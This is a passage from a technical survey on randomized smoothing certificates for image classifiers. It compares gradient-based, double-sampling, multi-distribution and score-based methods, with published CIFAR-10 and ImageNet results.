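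The available measurements show a much smaller benefit than a factor of 7. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) certified networks trained on noisy images, using the same three noise levels and the same number of copies for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With the ordinary certificate, 10.2% of CIFAR-10 images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.5. The same share of ImageNet images reached radius 2.25, which is 1.5 times as large. Yang and colleagues likewise found ℓ1 radii of the same order on the two datasets.

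This comparison does not test the argument cleanly, because ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and its pictures are not enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. The highest noise level was also $\sigma=1.0$, below the 1.75 the argument suggests. But Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier already mislabelled more than half of the images at $\sigma=1$, so raising the noise further would lower accuracy a lot. A fair test would use the same pictures and classes at several resolutions and choose the best $\sigma$ for each resolution.

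The task can matter more than the number of values. In the same experiments, 88.4% of handwritten digits were classified correctly and certified at radius 1.0, compared with 18.9% of CIFAR-10 images, although a digit has only a quarter as many values. High resolution can help when the extra pixels repeat information, but on these benchmarks the ℓ∞ radius has still shrunk.

### The slope of the vote

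A certifier can extract more information from the same noisy copies by using each copy's position along with its label. If $A$ appears mostly on copies to one side of $x$, moving towards the other side will probably reduce its vote. The gradient of the smoothed score gives the direction in which the vote for $A$ rises fastest and the rate at which it rises.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, calculate it from labels alone. Let $h(z)$ be 1 if $f$ labels $z$ as $A$ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the smoothed score is

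$$\nabla p_A(x)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon\,h(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

The certifier records which noise vectors led to label $A$, sets the others to zero, and averages them all, so the base classifier does not need a gradient.

This information can increase the radius because the worst case in Theorem 1 is a half-space, which has the steepest possible slope for its $p_A$. If the measured slope is lower, $f$ cannot be that worst case. The new worst case for an ℓ2 perturbation is a slab, where $f$ returns $A$ only between two parallel boundaries. The radius increases most when the slope is zero and the slab is centred on $x$.

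| $p_A$ | Radius from $p_A$ alone | Radius if the slope is also known to be zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.25\sigma$ | $0.68\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | $1.28\sigma$ | $1.64\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.58\sigma$ |

The gain from knowing the slope is large for close votes and small for lopsided ones. In Cohen and colleagues' one-dimensional example, where $B$ occupies a short interval around zero, $p_A$ is 0.54 and the slope at zero is zero by symmetry. Knowing the slope raises the certified radius from 0.10 to 0.43, although the true radius is infinite.

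Estimating the whole gradient is hard in high dimensions. Mohapatra and colleagues put the number of samples needed at 10 billion for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly a trillion for an ImageNet image. But an ℓ2 certificate requires only the gradient's length. To estimate it, they split the noisy copies into two halves, compute an average vector from each, and take the inner product of the two averages. Both averages contain the true gradient, but their sampling errors are independent and so largely cancel in the inner product.

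This reduced the requirement to 200,000 copies for CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million for ImageNet. The ℓ2 radii improved only marginally, but the ℓ1 radii improved much more, because the worst ℓ1 perturbation changes a single value, and a gradient spread over thousands of values has a small component in that direction. Uniform noise still gave larger ℓ1 radii, but it performs poorly against ℓ2 perturbations, so Mohapatra and colleagues' method was better for an operator who needs both kinds of radius.

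For ℓ∞, the relevant quantity is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The number of copies needed to estimate it grows in proportion to the dimension, and even four million copies per CIFAR-10 image gave only a small gain.

In principle, the certifier could also use second and higher derivatives. Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the derivatives of a Gaussian-smoothed score at one point determine the score everywhere, so a certifier that knew all of them perfectly could find the exact region in which $A$ keeps a majority. The barrier theorems do not apply to such a certificate because it uses more than $p_A$, even though it uses only labels and a single noise distribution. The obstacle is the number of queries needed to estimate the derivatives.

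### Label counts from a second distribution

In double sampling, the method of Li and colleagues, the system still votes with its usual noise, but the certifier also draws noisy copies of the input from a second distribution and counts how often they get label $A$. It then looks for the worst classifier that matches both this count and the one under the usual noise.

The earlier four-cell example shows how this can help. The cells hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the copies of $x$, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the copies of $x+\delta$. At $p_A=0.7$, the worst-case classifier gives $A$ only 30% of the vote at $x+\delta$.

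Now suppose all copies from the second distribution fall in cells 2 and 3 and get label $A$. The worst classifier must then return $A$ on both cells, which hold 50% of the copies of $x$. It can make up the remaining 20% by returning $A$ on half of cell 1. These regions hold $20\%+30\%+5\%=55\%$ of the copies of $x+\delta$, so $A$ keeps its majority.

For images, Li and colleagues use a second noise distribution that either contains only the shorter vectors or has a smaller spread. A classifier often makes fewer mistakes on images with this noise added. Ordinary Gaussian noise is a poor basis for this comparison because in high dimensions almost all of its vectors have nearly the same length. Li and colleagues therefore replace the voting noise with a generalised Gaussian, whose vectors have the same root-mean-square length but vary much more in length. The deployed system must also use this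 noise.

Their main theorem assumes that $f$ returns the correct label on essentially all Gaussian noise vectors shorter than some length $T$, and that a fixed share of the noise is that short. For a sufficiently large $d$ and a suitable generalised Gaussian, double sampling then certifies

$$R\ge0.02\,\sigma\sqrt d.$$

At $\sigma=0.5$, this gives an ℓ2 radius of 3.9 for a full-size ImageNet picture, about twice the largest radius that ordinary Gaussian smoothing can certify with 100,000 copies. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius is about 2.6/255 and no longer shrinks as the dimension grows.

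But no finite sample can establish the assumption. Even if all 50,000 copies from the second distribution get label $A$, the certifier has to allow for a small share of errors. Li and colleagues found in simulations that this allowance quickly suppresses the $\sqrt d$ growth. The method avoids the barrier when the label probabilities are known exactly, but gives a smaller improvement when they have to be estimated.

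That improvement was measured on 1,000 test images per dataset. Both methods used 100,000 noisy copies per image. Double sampling split both the copies and $\alpha$ equally between the two distributions. The table shows certified accuracy for networks trained with Consistency, a method that encourages a network to give similar outputs on different noisy copies of an image.

| ℓ2 radius | CIFAR-10, ordinary certificate | CIFAR-10, double sampling | ImageNet, ordinary certificate | ImageNet, double sampling |
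|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9% | 52.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| 1.0 | 32.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% | 39.3% |
| 2.0 | 13.8% | 15.3% | 19.1% | 22.6% |
| 3.0 | 5.1% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 10.4% |

In an earlier test in the same paper, double sampling roughly doubled the radii, but the network was trained on ordinary Gaussian noise and smoothed with generalised Gaussian noise. Training on the same noise used for smoothing improved the ordinary certificate, so double sampling gave a smaller improvement.

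The comparison also holds the voting noise fixed. The generalised Gaussian is not the best choice for an ordinary certificate, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that standard Gaussian smoothing with strong training performs about as well as their method or slightly better.

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* reproduced the results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and their CIFAR-10 figures were within 1.7% of the published ones. They also tried the method with standard Gaussian noise. The table gives their average certified radii on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$. SmoothMix is another training method designed for smoothing.

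| Training | Generalised noise, ordinary certificate | Generalised noise, double sampling | Standard Gaussian, ordinary certificate | Standard Gaussian, double sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.503 | 0.496 |
| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.658 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.691 |

In every row, the ordinary certificate with standard Gaussian noise gives the largest radius. Double sampling recovers part of the radius lost with generalised noise, but slightly reduces the radius with standard noise. This reduction is probably due to splitting the copies, since the second count adds little when all the noise vectors have nearly the same length. Gupta and colleagues lacked the computing power to test ImageNet, and some of their CIFAR-10 runs took more than 60 hours on one graphics processor. Li and colleagues found that classifiers come closer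 to satisfying the theorem's assumption on ImageNet.

In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) adjusted how quickly the density of the generalised noise falls with distance. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4 percentage points over the original version of double sampling. A slower fall gave better theoretical radii when the assumption about short noise held, but a faster one worked better for real networks, which satisfy that assumption only partly. The same change made almost no difference to ordinary smoothing with noise of the standard Gaussian type, so searching for better noise seems more promising with double sampling.

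### Many noise distributions

A certifier can learn as much about $f$ as it wants from labels alone if it queries $f$ with enough noise distributions. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, separate the noise that defines $g$ from the noise used to study $f$. The certifier can then query $f$ with any number of distributions without changing the deployed vote or reducing its accuracy.

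Suppose $f$ returns $B$ inside a very narrow cone with its tip at $x$, and $A$ everywhere else. Nearly all noisy copies of $x$, and of every nearby point, get label $A$. But $p_A$, measured under a single noise distribution, does not determine whether the boundary is a cone or flat, so the ordinary certificate has to allow for a flat one. The narrower the cone, the more the certificate underestimates the vote that $A$ would keep.

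Ettedgui and colleagues also devised a test for such cases that uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball. If the ordinary certificate is exact at $x$, the vote for $A$ must fall when the ball gets slightly larger. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with this noise, the vote rose for nearly half of the correctly labelled images, so the ordinary certificate was too conservative for those images, though the test does not measure by how much.

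To remove the gap, the certifier divides the input space into a fine grid and queries $f$ with uniform noise in one cell at a time. It uses the label counts to estimate how much of each cell has label $A$. As the cells get smaller, it can calculate the vote at any nearby input more precisely, and the certificate approaches the best possible one for that $f$.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension, so certifying an image would take far more queries than anyone could make. Ettedgui and colleagues show that far fewer distributions are enough if the certifier already knows something about the shape of the decision boundary, but an outsider with label-only access usually does not. Their theorem proves that labels impose no fixed limit on the certificate, but the number of queries needed still limits it in practice.

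More information also cannot certify a radius larger than the true radius of $g$. When Cohen and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier, they found label changes within twice the certified radius for 53% of the images. For those images, no certification method could double the radius unless the classifier or its noise changed. Li and colleagues proved that, under standard Gaussian smoothing, their assumption about short noise does not guarantee a radius proportional to $\sqrt d$, whichever certification method is used.

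### What scores and structure add

A certifier who can see scores can distinguish a confident answer from a marginal one. The label counts are the same whether $f$ gives label $A$ a score of 0.99 or 0.51 on the same majority of noisy copies, but the higher score suggests a much larger margin.

Dvijotham and colleagues used this information in 2020 in what they called the full-information setting. Their method replaces the shifted noise distributions with the larger set of all distributions within a certain f-divergence of the original noise. An f-divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and the Rényi bound described earlier relies on a closely related measure. The method then finds the lowest average score that label $A$ could have under any distribution in the set. This is a convex optimisation problem whose solution depends on the full distribution of scores over the noisy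 copies.

According to Ettedgui and colleagues, the resulting certificates were slightly better than existing ones. Yang and colleagues put the computing time at about 100 times that of a method based on $p_A$ alone. Dvijotham and colleagues also had a version for certifiers who know only the label probabilities, but Yang and colleagues found its radii too loose in practice for non-Gaussian noise.

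The full-information method works with any architecture that returns scores. It cannot be used with an API that returns only a label, and it gives no extra benefit for hand-written rules that output only a label. If the certificate concerns the average score, the deployed system must also choose its label by average score, because the majority label can differ.

Knowing the model's structure can also help. Lee and colleagues used the structure of a decision tree to get better certificates against changes to a few features, but their calculation applies only to trees. Delattre and colleagues' adjustment, described earlier, relies on a limit on how fast the scores of $f$ can change.

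The benefit of that limit depends on how gradual the change has to be compared with the noise. If a score between 0 and 1 can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance, it needs a distance of at least $1/K$ to rise from 0 to 1. The smoothed score then has a maximum slope of

$$K\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2K\sigma}\right)-1\right),$$

compared with $0.4/\sigma$ without the limit. At $\sigma=0.5$, increasing the radius of a close vote by 10% requires a $K$ of about 1.3. The lowest value Delattre and colleagues estimated was 3.8.

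A sound certificate needs a proven limit rather than an estimate. This requirement excludes black-box models and, in practice, most large networks that were not designed to have such a limit. Networks built to have a small, known $K$ meet it, but they can already be certified deterministically without smoothing.
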